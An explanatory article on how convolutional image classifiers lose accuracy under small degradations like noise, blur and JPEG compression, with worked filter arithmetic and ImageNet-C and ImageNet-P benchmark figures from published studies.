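# Sensitivity of convolutional networks to small image degradations

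## Filters, activations and kinds of image degradation

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes, such as breeds of dog or types of vehicle. It can mislabel a photograph that has lost only a little quality. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat that a well-known network, VGG-16, correctly labels "Persian cat". Mild blurring changes the label to "toy poodle", and mild random noise changes it to "chow-chow", another breed of dog. A person still sees the cat in both versions. VGG-16 kept the correct label when Dodge and Karam compressed the photograph or lowered its contrast.

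The blur in this case replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The noise adds a random amount with a variance of 50 to every colour value, so each value typically changes by about 7 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

### From pixels to a label

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale them to between 0 and 1.

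The first layer of the network slides filters over these grids. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. A non-linear step follows. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. With x for the patch of pixels, w for the weights and b for the bias, the result is

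a = max(0, w·x + b)

and this number a is the filter's activation at that position.

Suppose a 3×3 filter for a greyscale image has −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right column, with a bias of −0.5. Over a patch with values of 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8. The bias lowers it to 1.3, and ReLU leaves that unchanged. Over an evenly grey patch, the weighted sum is 0, the bias lowers it to −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 0. If the first patch is reversed, so that it is bright on the left and dark on the right, the result is −2.3 before ReLU and 0 after it. The filter therefore has a positive activation only where brightness rises clearly from left to right, as at the left edge of a pale object against a dark background. This kind of edge is the filter's feature, which means the property of the input that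 it represents.

In a real network, training sets these weights. A cost function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight and bias would alter the cost, and the training program adjusts them all slightly to lower it. The networks that Dodge and Karam tested had been trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

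A filter uses the same weights at every position, so it can detect its feature anywhere in the image. Its activations, arranged by position, form a feature map, also called a channel. A layer has many filters and produces one map per filter. VGG-CNN-S, another of the tested networks, has 96 filters of 7 × 7 in its first layer. Each filter in the second layer covers all 96 of the resulting maps at once, so a 3 × 3 filter there would need 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 weights.

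Most networks also shrink the maps in deeper layers. One way is to move the filter in larger steps. The step length is called the stride, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the resulting map. Another way is pooling. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest activation in each small window, typically 2 × 2 with a stride of 2. Dodge and Karam reason that pooling makes the network less sensitive to noise in the filters' responses and lets the next layer cover more of the image without larger filters. Even without pooling, that coverage grows with depth. With 3 × 3 filters, an activation in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 × 5 and one in the third on 7 × 7. Early filters can thus represent edges and blobs of colour, while later ones combine these into larger patterns and parts of objects.

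VGG-16 has 13 such convolutional layers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output draws on every activation of the layer before. The last of them produces one score per class, the logit. A final step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the network's label is the class with the highest probability, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out. For a class i with logit zᵢ the probability is

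pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three classes, that the logits are 5 for Persian cat, 4 for chow-chow and 3 for toy poodle. The probabilities come to 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the cat's logit falls by 0.6 and the chow-chow's rises by 0.6, they become 41, 49 and 10 per cent, and the label changes. Nothing in the picture has to look much like a dog for this to happen. A rival's logit only has to end up on top.

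### Degradations and where they arise

A degradation is a loss of image quality that leaves the depicted object recognisable. Typical examples are noise, blur, compression and fog, which research papers often call "corruptions". Several research communities sort them into incompatible categories. To unify these categories, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, label every degradation by the stage of imaging at which it mainly arises and by its main visual effect.

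The stages build on an earlier model of how an image is made. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes a scene with its weather and lighting, a sensor that captures it, and a "renderer" that processes or compresses the result. Becker and colleagues use a similar sequence but add a stage for faults in the hardware that carries the data.

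| Stage | What happens there | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather or dirt comes between the object and the camera | Fog, snow, frost, spatter |
| Optics and sensor | The lens is out of focus, the camera moves, or the sensor records light imprecisely | Defocus blur, motion blur, Gaussian noise, shot noise |
| Processing and compression | Software alters or discards image data | JPEG artefacts, pixelation, wrong white balance |
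| Transfer and system | Electronics fail between the sensor and the finished file | Memory errors, a faulty data cable |

Combining each stage of origin with each effect gives twelve groups. The stage matters because degradations that look alike can arise in different ways. Blur is the clearest example. Defocus blur depends on the aperture, the focus setting and the distance of the object, while motion blur depends on how the camera and object move while the shutter is open. A camera's software can also smooth an image, often evenly across the whole frame. Good results on one kind of blur therefore don't guarantee good results on another, even when a viewer could hardly tell the two blurred images apart.

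Some of the taxonomy's category assignments are debatable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that bit errors can cause impulse noise (isolated pixels with extreme values), whereas Becker and colleagues classify it as a sensor degradation. Low contrast can come from the light in the scene, but the taxonomy lists it under processing. Becker and colleagues treat such mixed cases as a matter of convention, which seems right for a scheme meant to make test results comparable.

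A sideways shift of a pixel or two fits the definition of a degradation poorly, since it does not reduce image quality. Researchers study it alongside degradations because it is also a minor change that leaves the object just as recognisable.

### Measuring the size of a change

Benchmarks usually grade a degradation by severity, from 1 (weakest) to 5. ImageNet-C, the test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet photographs, has 15 types of degradation at five levels each. The levels are program settings, such as the width of a blur, and do not form a common scale. Becker and colleagues checked this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change. It is measured in decibels, and higher values mean a smaller change. Gaussian blur at level 3 measured 22.9 decibels in the ImageNet-C version and 27.4 in a version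 from research on image quality, whose level 1 left the picture practically unchanged. The noise on the Persian cat measures about 31 decibels, so by this measure it is milder than the weakest Gaussian noise in the ImageNet-C version, which measures 22.3.

Work on deliberately constructed changes mostly uses norms instead. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered and the original image, one entry per pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of that list:

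‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, whatever its sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

For an image with 150,528 values, the two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders:

| Change | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one step out of 255 | 0.004 | 1.5 |
| A single value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise with variance 50, as on the cat | about 0.12 | about 10.8 |
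| Black and white stripes, one pixel wide, move sideways by one pixel | 1 | 388 |

The first change is 250 times smaller than the second in L-infinity but 1.5 times as large in L2. Both norms fail in the last row, where every value in the striped image flips between black and white. The change is as large as either norm allows, but a viewer would barely notice it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same objection with slight rotations and shifts, and adds that a change with a small norm can sometimes greatly alter what a person sees. Carlini and Wagner also concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. A norm is a sensible measure of faint noise spread over a picture but a poor measure of shifts. Fog or a change of brightness can also have a large norm and leave the object clearly visible.

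### Adversarial perturbations, other kinds of picture and misleading cues

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a given network err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's loss, then moved every value in the harmful direction by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In their best-known picture, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, this changed the network's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

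Such a perturbation may look like noise, but it comes about in a different way. Fog and sensor noise arise without regard to the network that will later process the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference into two formulas. For a network f, an image x and its correct label y, robustness to degradations is the average of

P( f(c(x)) = y )

over degradations c, weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is the minimum of

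P( f(x + δ) = y )

over all changes δ whose norm stays below a small limit. One is an average case and the other a worst case, so a result about adversarial perturbations does not automatically carry over to a blurred or noisy photograph.

Images can also differ from the training set without being noisy or blurred. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a king penguin and a cartoon of one, where the training set contains photographs. Such a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it is used on is called a distribution shift. This broad definition also covers foggy pictures if the training set had none. Drenkow and colleagues define the term more narrowly, using the example of a network that reads street signs. They count snow on a sign in Florida as a degradation, because it is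 a rare event within the same world of images. Signs from another country count as a shift because their different shapes and language change that world. The difficulty with this rule is that someone first has to decide which world of images the network is for.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Photographs often show maples with red or yellow autumn leaves and oaks with green ones, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had learned to use leaf colour as a cue for the species. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) recoloured autumn maples green, which changed the network's classification from maple to oak for two of the photographs. The recoloured pictures were still sharp and free of noise.

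### Spurious activations

"Spurious" can also describe an activation that signals a feature the image does not contain. The edge filter described above can produce one. Over an evenly grey wall with pixel values of 0.5, its activation is 0. If noise lowers the three values on the left by 0.1 and raises the three on the right by 0.1, the weighted sum becomes 0.6, the bias reduces it to 0.1, and ReLU lets it through. The filter now signals an edge. The arithmetic is correct, because the noisy pixels do contain a faint step in brightness, but the activation is spurious because the wall itself has no edge. Random noise will seldom line up with a filter's weights this neatly, whereas an adversarial perturbation can be computed to do so.

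The idea draws heavily on work on adversarial images. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for a clean photograph of a digital clock and an adversarial copy in which no pixel value differed by more than 16 on a 256-level scale. For the clean photograph, the activations were mainly on meaningful parts of the image. For the copy, which the network labelled "space heater", they also appeared in irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues call these extra activations "hallucinated". They found them easy to see but hard to quantify, because the overall size of activations also varies with a network's design and training.

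Their interpretation assumes, as they state, that a strong activation means some particular content is present. This is easy to check for an edge filter, but it is often unclear what a filter deep in a network represents. Until someone establishes what such a filter's activation normally indicates, a change in it shows only that the filter responds differently to the degraded image than to the clean one.

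Spurious correlations need to be treated separately from spurious activations because they involve features that are really in the image. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) follows the common usage in which "core features" keep the same relation to the label in training and in use, while "spurious features" do not. Green leaves are a spurious feature of oaks in this sense. A filter that detects green in a green maple is working properly, and the error occurs when later layers treat green as evidence of an oak. In a spurious activation, the filter responds to a feature that isn't there, which can happen even if every link the network has learned between features and labels is sound.

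A spurious activation can leave the label unchanged if it is too weak or if it adds as much to the correct class's score as to the scores of other classes. The label can also change without any spurious activation, for instance when blur removes the fine detail on which the correct class depended and its score falls below another class's unchanged score.

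## How far small degradations change the label

Researchers measure a network's sensitivity to degradation in several ways, and the measures do not always rank networks in the same order. The simplest is accuracy at a given severity, the share of degraded images that the network labels correctly. Subtracting this from the accuracy on clean images gives the gap, in percentage points. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-18 correctly labelled 69.2 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs and, on average, 32.9 per cent of the images in ImageNet-C, a gap of 36.3 points. These figures concern ordinary degradations, not adversarial perturbations.

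Accuracy can stay the same while many labels change. Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, mirrored photographs of birds from left to right. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, named the right species in 62.56 per cent of cases both before and after, yet its label changed for 14.05 per cent of the images. A simple identity in *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, accounts for this. For M test images,

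M × (accuracy after − accuracy before) = n(wrong → right) − n(right → wrong)

For the mirrored birds, the two counts on the right side of the equation must have been equal. Changes from one wrong label to another are not in the equation. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often the label changes.

Whether the label of a particular image changes depends on its margin, the difference between the highest logit and the second highest. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that a label can change only if

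margin ≤ |change in the top class's logit| + largest |change in any other logit|

In the invented example of the Persian cat, the margin was 1, and the two leading logits each changed by 0.6, for a total change of 1.2. A total larger than the margin is necessary for the two classes to swap places, but it is not sufficient. If both logits had risen by 0.6, the total would have been the same, but the cat would still have had the higher logit.

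### Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C

Some degradations are harder than others, so raw error rates are difficult to combine. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each network with AlexNet. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that network f mislabels under degradation c at severity s. The corruption error for one type of degradation is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

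and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

mCE(f) = (1/15) × Σ CE(f, c)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. The table shows the calculation for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's error rates and ResNet-50's corruption errors, and multiplying the two gives ResNet-50's approximate error rates.

| Degradation | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's average error (%) | ResNet-50's CE |
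|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 73 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 77 | 83 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 62 | 75 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 82.6 | 74 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 61 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 64 | 80 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 68 | 78 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 62 | 75 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 61 | 71 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 55 | 85 |
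| Pixelation | 71.8 | 55 | 77 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 | 77 |

For Gaussian noise, 71 divided by 88.6 is 0.80, or 80 on the usual scale. The 15 values in the last column add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding.

ResNet-50 mislabels 23.9 per cent of clean photographs, and every type of degradation in the table raises that error rate. Noise and frosted-glass blur raise it the most, roughly tripling it. A change of brightness adds only about 8 percentage points.

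### Flip rate on ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test set, ImageNet-P, for changes too slight to count as serious damage. It turns each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences each frame differs a little from the one before, for example because the picture has grown slightly brighter or moved sideways by one pixel. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the label changes. For m sequences of n frames each, with xᵢ,ⱼ for frame j of sequence i,

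FP(f) = [number of pairs with f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)] / [m(n − 1)]

For noise sequences, the test instead compares every noisy frame with the clean photograph, because the noise in one frame is unrelated to the noise in the next. Dividing a network's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this rate over ten types of change gives the mean flip rate.

When the frames gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its label at 15.6 per cent of steps, or between four and five times per photograph over 30 steps. The flip rate divides this probability by AlexNet's, which was 23.53 per cent, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66 per cent. ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 48 per cent on the same sequences, so it still changed its label at about one step in nine.

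The flip rate does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so a network that gave every image the same label would have a perfect score. Networks can also rank differently on flip rate and mCE. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

### Early measurements

Before these benchmarks existed, researchers chose their own degradations and how strong to make them. Dodge and Karam tested VGG-16, VGG-CNN-S, GoogLeNet and a version of AlexNet on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class.

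| Degradation | Range tested | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 1 to 9 pixels | Fell considerably even at moderate levels |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 10 to 100, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Fell considerably, to below 20 per cent on average at a level of 90 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting from 20 down to 2 | Little loss until the setting fell below 10 |
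| JPEG2000 compression | 40 down to 20 decibels | Little loss until quality fell below 30 decibels |
| Lower contrast | Blending with plain grey in ten steps | Comparatively small loss |

Dodge and Karam judged that a person could easily recognise the objects at a noise level of 90. The noise that changed the Persian cat's label to chow-chow had a standard deviation of only 7, below the weakest level in this experiment. A threshold based on average accuracy may therefore not hold for an individual photograph.

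Small degradations also lowered accuracy when the classes looked alike. Rodner and colleagues fine-tuned three ImageNet-trained networks to distinguish 200 species of North American birds. Setting 4 per cent of pixel values to zero, independently in each colour channel, lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet and by about 10 for VGG-19, although the images looked almost unchanged. Random changes in brightness with a standard deviation of 16 lowered AlexNet's accuracy on a collection of flower photographs from 87.0 to 43.6 per cent. Noise that altered only colour saturation had little effect on accuracy.

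In *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compared a wider range of designs than the previous two studies. They trained six networks on clean pictures and tested them with three kinds of noise, two kinds of blur and JPEG compression. They used photographs from only eight classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and fruit, and a second collection of artificial digit images. Compression made no significant difference above a quality setting of 20. Below that, ResNet-50 and MobileNet lost accuracy sharply, while the VGG networks lost less. The VGG networks also did better than ResNet-50 under blur.

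The studies agree that moderate noise and blur are harmful and that JPEG compression does little harm until the quality setting is quite low. They disagree about whether depth makes a network more robust. Dodge and Karam found that the deeper VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the two shallower networks. Roy and colleagues suspected that depth makes a network more sensitive. Much of their evidence came from a capsule network, a shallow design that works with groups of neurons. It was less accurate than the others on clean images but more robust to noise and blur. Adding layers from VGG-19 made it more accurate on clean images but less robust.

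In the larger ImageNet-C test, the deeper networks in each family do better, which counts against a general penalty for depth. The mCE falls from 93.5 for VGG-11 to 88.9 for VGG-19, and from 84.7 for ResNet-18 to 76.7 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also does better than VGG-19, the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found. The ImageNet-C result is the safer guide to standard networks because it covers 1,000 classes and many more photographs.

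### Scores of newer networks

Scores on ImageNet-C have improved a good deal since 2019. Yang and colleagues report results for standard networks trained without their own proposed method. Their ordinary ResNet-50 has the usual mCE of 76.7. A newer training recipe, with 600 passes through the training photographs instead of 90 and stronger random alterations of them, lowers it to 66.5. ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, reaches 53.6 with a modern recipe. But the newer recipe barely helped MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones, whose mCE fell only from 86.2 to 86.1.

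Networks with the same design can also have noticeably different scores. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, gives the base version an mCE of 46.8, almost 7 points better than the copy that Yang and colleagues tested. The paper's version is slightly less accurate on clean images, at 83.8 per cent against 84.0. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, so an mCE applies to a particular trained network rather than to its architecture in general.

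*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) reports a score of 42.5 for a convolutional network that multiplies filter outputs together instead of using a step such as ReLU. The network was trained only on the usual ImageNet photographs. The largest ConvNeXt, which was also trained on a bigger version of ImageNet, scores 38.8. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the lowest of these scores, 19.6, for a vision transformer, a non-convolutional network that relates patches of an image to one another. It has 7 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as ConvNeXt-base.

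### Better robustness or just better accuracy?

A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will tend to make fewer on degraded ones too, which lowers its mCE. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE. It subtracts the clean error rate from every error rate before comparing the network with AlexNet:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

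For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this ratio is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104 per cent. ResNet-50's average over all types of degradation is 105 per cent, so degradation reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

That conclusion understates ResNet-50's robustness, because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. AlexNet labels 56.5 per cent of clean photographs correctly, and impulse noise lowered that by 48.8 percentage points. The noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 53 points, from 76.1 per cent. ResNet-50 therefore kept about 31 per cent of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 per cent for AlexNet.

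The next table extends this comparison to newer networks. The ImageNet-C accuracies are approximate. They are calculated from the published errors for each corruption type, assuming Yang and colleagues used the same AlexNet error rates as Hendrycks and Dietterich. The identical scores for the older networks suggest that they did.

| Network | mCE | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
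|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 56.5 | 21 | 35 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 39 | 37 | 51 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 66.5 | 80.7 | 47 | 33 | 59 |
| ConvNeXt-base, newer recipe | 53.6 | 84.0 | 58 | 26 | 69 |

Whether AlexNet or ResNet-50 is more robust depends on whether one measures the percentage points of accuracy lost or the share of clean accuracy kept. The later networks improve on both measures, so better clean accuracy does not fully explain their lower mCE. Their accuracy still drops by between 25 and 33 percentage points on degraded images.

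Networks with similar clean accuracy can also differ in mCE. Wang and colleagues list ConvNeXt-base at 83.8 per cent clean accuracy and Swin-B, a transformer, at 83.5 per cent, but their mCE values are 46.8 and 54.4. The difference was larger in *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test with handwritten Tamil characters. Two small networks, MnasNet and ShuffleNet, were more than 97 per cent accurate on clean characters, yet their mCE was 1.85 and 1.55, relative to a VGG-16 network set at 1.00. ConvNeXt scored 0.75. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, the ranking by mCE again differed from the ranking by relative loss. Models with high clean accuracy tended to do well on mCE even where others lost a smaller share of what they had gained from the image.

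### What the average hides

A model's mCE can improve while its error on some types of degradation gets worse. With the newer recipe, ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 66 to 48.8 for fog but rose from 77 to 80.7 for pixelation. MobileNetV2's error for pixelation under its newer recipe was 115.6, which is worse than AlexNet's. The mCE also gives all 15 types equal weight, though a camera on a foggy road and a scanner that compresses its files would need quite different weights.

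Differences between types partly reflect how strong the benchmark's designers made each one. In the decibel measurements by Becker and colleagues, where higher values mean smaller pixel changes, the strongest JPEG compression (24.4) changed the pixels less than the weakest Gaussian noise (22.3). Within a type, a higher level does not always change the pixels more. Elastic distortion measured 12.8 decibels at level 2 and 18.7 at level 3. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for some of this unevenness, but only to the extent that the same settings raise the error rates of both AlexNet and the network under test.

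*SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity level 5, the strongest, because it often obscures the object. Errors on such images are weak evidence of sensitivity to small degradations, yet level 5 supplies a fifth of the test images behind every mCE. For CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, *SwordBench* found a visible loss of accuracy from level 3 for Gaussian noise and from level 4 for shot noise. Results for each level are therefore more informative than the mCE about when accuracy starts to fall.

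Averages over classes can also mislead. Turning the photographs upside down cut AlexNet's accuracy from 62.6 to 27.1 per cent on birds but only from 87.0 to 75.9 per cent on flowers, which look much the same either way up. Sensitivity also varied among the bird photographs. Rodner and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of just 1 and compared the 100 photographs whose scores changed most with the 100 whose scores changed least. The sensitive photographs often showed birds with little contrast and had a narrower mix of colours, while many of the stable ones showed birds with distinctive colour patterns.

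## Which filters respond wrongly to a degraded image

The Sobel filter, a standard 3 × 3 edge detector, has the weights −1, 0 and +1 in its top row, −2, 0 and +2 in the middle row, and −1, 0 and +1 in the bottom row. Like the simpler edge filter described earlier, it gives a weighted sum of 0 over an evenly grey patch. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes every pixel of that patch independently. The weighted sum then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of

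0.1 × ‖w‖₂ = 0.1 × √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.1 × 3.46 ≈ 0.35

where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. With a bias of −0.5, the filter has a positive activation wherever the sum exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, this happens at about 7 per cent of positions. A 3 × 3 filter fits into a 224 × 224 image at 222 × 222 = 49,284 positions, so it signals an edge at more than 3,600 places on a patch that has none.

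ReLU makes these false responses harder to remove. The noise raises the weighted sum as often as it lowers it, so the changes would largely cancel if a later filter added up the sums from many positions. ReLU prevents this by removing the decreases. The remaining activations average about 0.15 where the filter responds and 0.012 over the whole patch, compared with exactly 0 on the clean patch, and adding up more positions does not remove this excess.

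Max pooling then spreads the false responses over a larger share of the map, because one false response is enough to make a window's pooled value positive. With 2 × 2 windows, about 22 per cent of the pooled values are positive. Near a real edge, pooling keeps the strong true response and discards the weak false ones. Dodge and Karam's view that pooling makes a network less sensitive to noise therefore holds better for the outline of an object than for an empty background.

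Blur can instead stop a filter from responding to weak but real edges. A sharp step in brightness of 0.2 gives the Sobel filter a weighted sum of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and, with a bias of −0.5, an activation of 0.3. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, as on the Persian cat, turns the step into a ramp. The filter's outer columns now differ by only 38 per cent of the step, so the sum falls to 0.3. Adding the bias makes it negative, and ReLU outputs 0. The blur raises the threshold for a response from a step of 0.125 to one of 0.33. Stronger edges still produce a response, but it is weaker and wider. For a step of 0.6, the activation falls from 1.9 to 0.4 and covers four columns of positions instead of two.

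Dodge and Karam saw a similar contrast when they displayed VGG-16's filter outputs for the Persian cat. Noise set off many activations in the first convolutional layer. The last layer's outputs did not look noisy, but they differed greatly from those for the clean photograph. Blur hardly changed the first layer's outputs but changed the last layer's considerably. Dodge and Karam conclude that small early differences grow through the network. They compared the outputs by eye and for only one photograph, so the comparison only illustrates the effect.

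### What learned filters let through

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of brightness. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. A filter's frequency response is the factor by which it strengthens or weakens each wave. The Sobel filter responds most to vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels, because one of its outer columns then falls on a bright band and the other on a dark band. It gives 0 for stripes that alternate every pixel, because both outer columns then fall on the same brightness.

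Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015) used this tool in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* to explain why noise disturbs convolutional networks. They first compared the Sobel filter with the Prewitt filter, which has −1s and +1s in its outer columns. For a pattern that flips its sign from row to row, the Sobel's row weights cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), while the Prewitt's leave a third of their full strength (1 − 1 + 1 = 1). They concluded that the Sobel filter tolerates noise better. This is true of noise concentrated in high frequencies, but independent pixel noise contains all frequencies equally, and the Prewitt filter handles it slightly better. For each unit of response to a straight edge, the Prewitt lets through 0.82 units of this noise (2.45 / 3), compared with 0.87 (3.46 / 4) for the Sobel.

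Learned filters were less selective than either. The first seven filters of GoogLeNet passed high frequencies as well as low and medium ones, so noise entered the feature maps only slightly weakened. The noise in this analysis was an adversarial perturbation of a single photograph. The accuracy tests in the same paper used Gaussian noise, with 100 noisy copies of every test image that a network had labelled correctly. The table shows how many of these copies were still labelled correctly by a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

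| Standard deviation of the noise (scale of 0 to 255) | Original network (%) | Images smoothed first (%) | Filters retrained on noisy images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 90.7 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 96.9 |
| 40 | 42.4 | 65.3 | 83.7 |

Smoothing removes useful detail along with the noise, so it helps only when the noise is strong. Retraining the convolutional layers worked much better, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by two percentage points. After retraining, the first layer passed a narrower band of frequencies. Heravi and colleagues attribute the improvement to this narrowing, but retraining also changed the deeper layers, which may have contributed.

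Two later studies intervened in the first layer more directly. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) controlled the proportions of high-, medium- and low-frequency filters there, and the resulting networks differed greatly in robustness. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, start from the idea that ordinary first-layer filters "fire erratically" when an image contains high frequencies. To discourage this, they added a penalty to the training loss for differences between neighbouring activations in the first layer's feature maps:

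penalty = λ × Σ ( |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)| + |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)| )

Here a(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j, the sum runs over all positions and maps, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, after training it on random mixtures of altered photographs. The penalty lowered the average error on degraded images from 40.9 to 35.9 per cent but raised the error on clean ones from 11.8 to 14.8 per cent. It helped against every high-frequency degradation but made results worse under fog and changes in brightness or contrast. Erratic responses to fine detail therefore contribute to errors on noisy images, but some of the responses the penalty suppresses are useful on clean ones.

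### Noise in the shape of a filter's preferred pattern

A filter's response also depends on how the noise is arranged. Suppose every pixel of the grey patch moves up or down by exactly 0.1. If the directions are random, the Sobel filter's sum exceeds 0.5 for 5 of the 64 possible combinations of signs, or 7.8 per cent of positions. If changes of the same size form vertical stripes two pixels wide, the sum reaches 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 at half of all positions, so the filter responds more than six times as often.

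Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, tested complete networks with patterns of this kind. Many first-layer filters of networks trained on photographs resemble Gabor kernels, which are small patches of stripes that fade towards the edge:

g(x, y) = κ exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) cos(2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω))

The bell-shaped factor makes the stripes fade, λ sets their frequency, and ω sets their direction. Adding such kernels at random points gives Gabor noise, which looks like irregular bands across the picture. Co and colleagues drew 1,000 patterns with random settings, limited the change in any pixel value to 12 on a scale of about 256 levels, and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they used 1,000 patterns in which each value moved up or down by 12 at random. The table gives the share of photographs whose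 label changed under the median pattern.

| Network | Gabor noise (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 34.9 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8 | 25.8 |
| VGG-19 | 55.5 | 21.0 |

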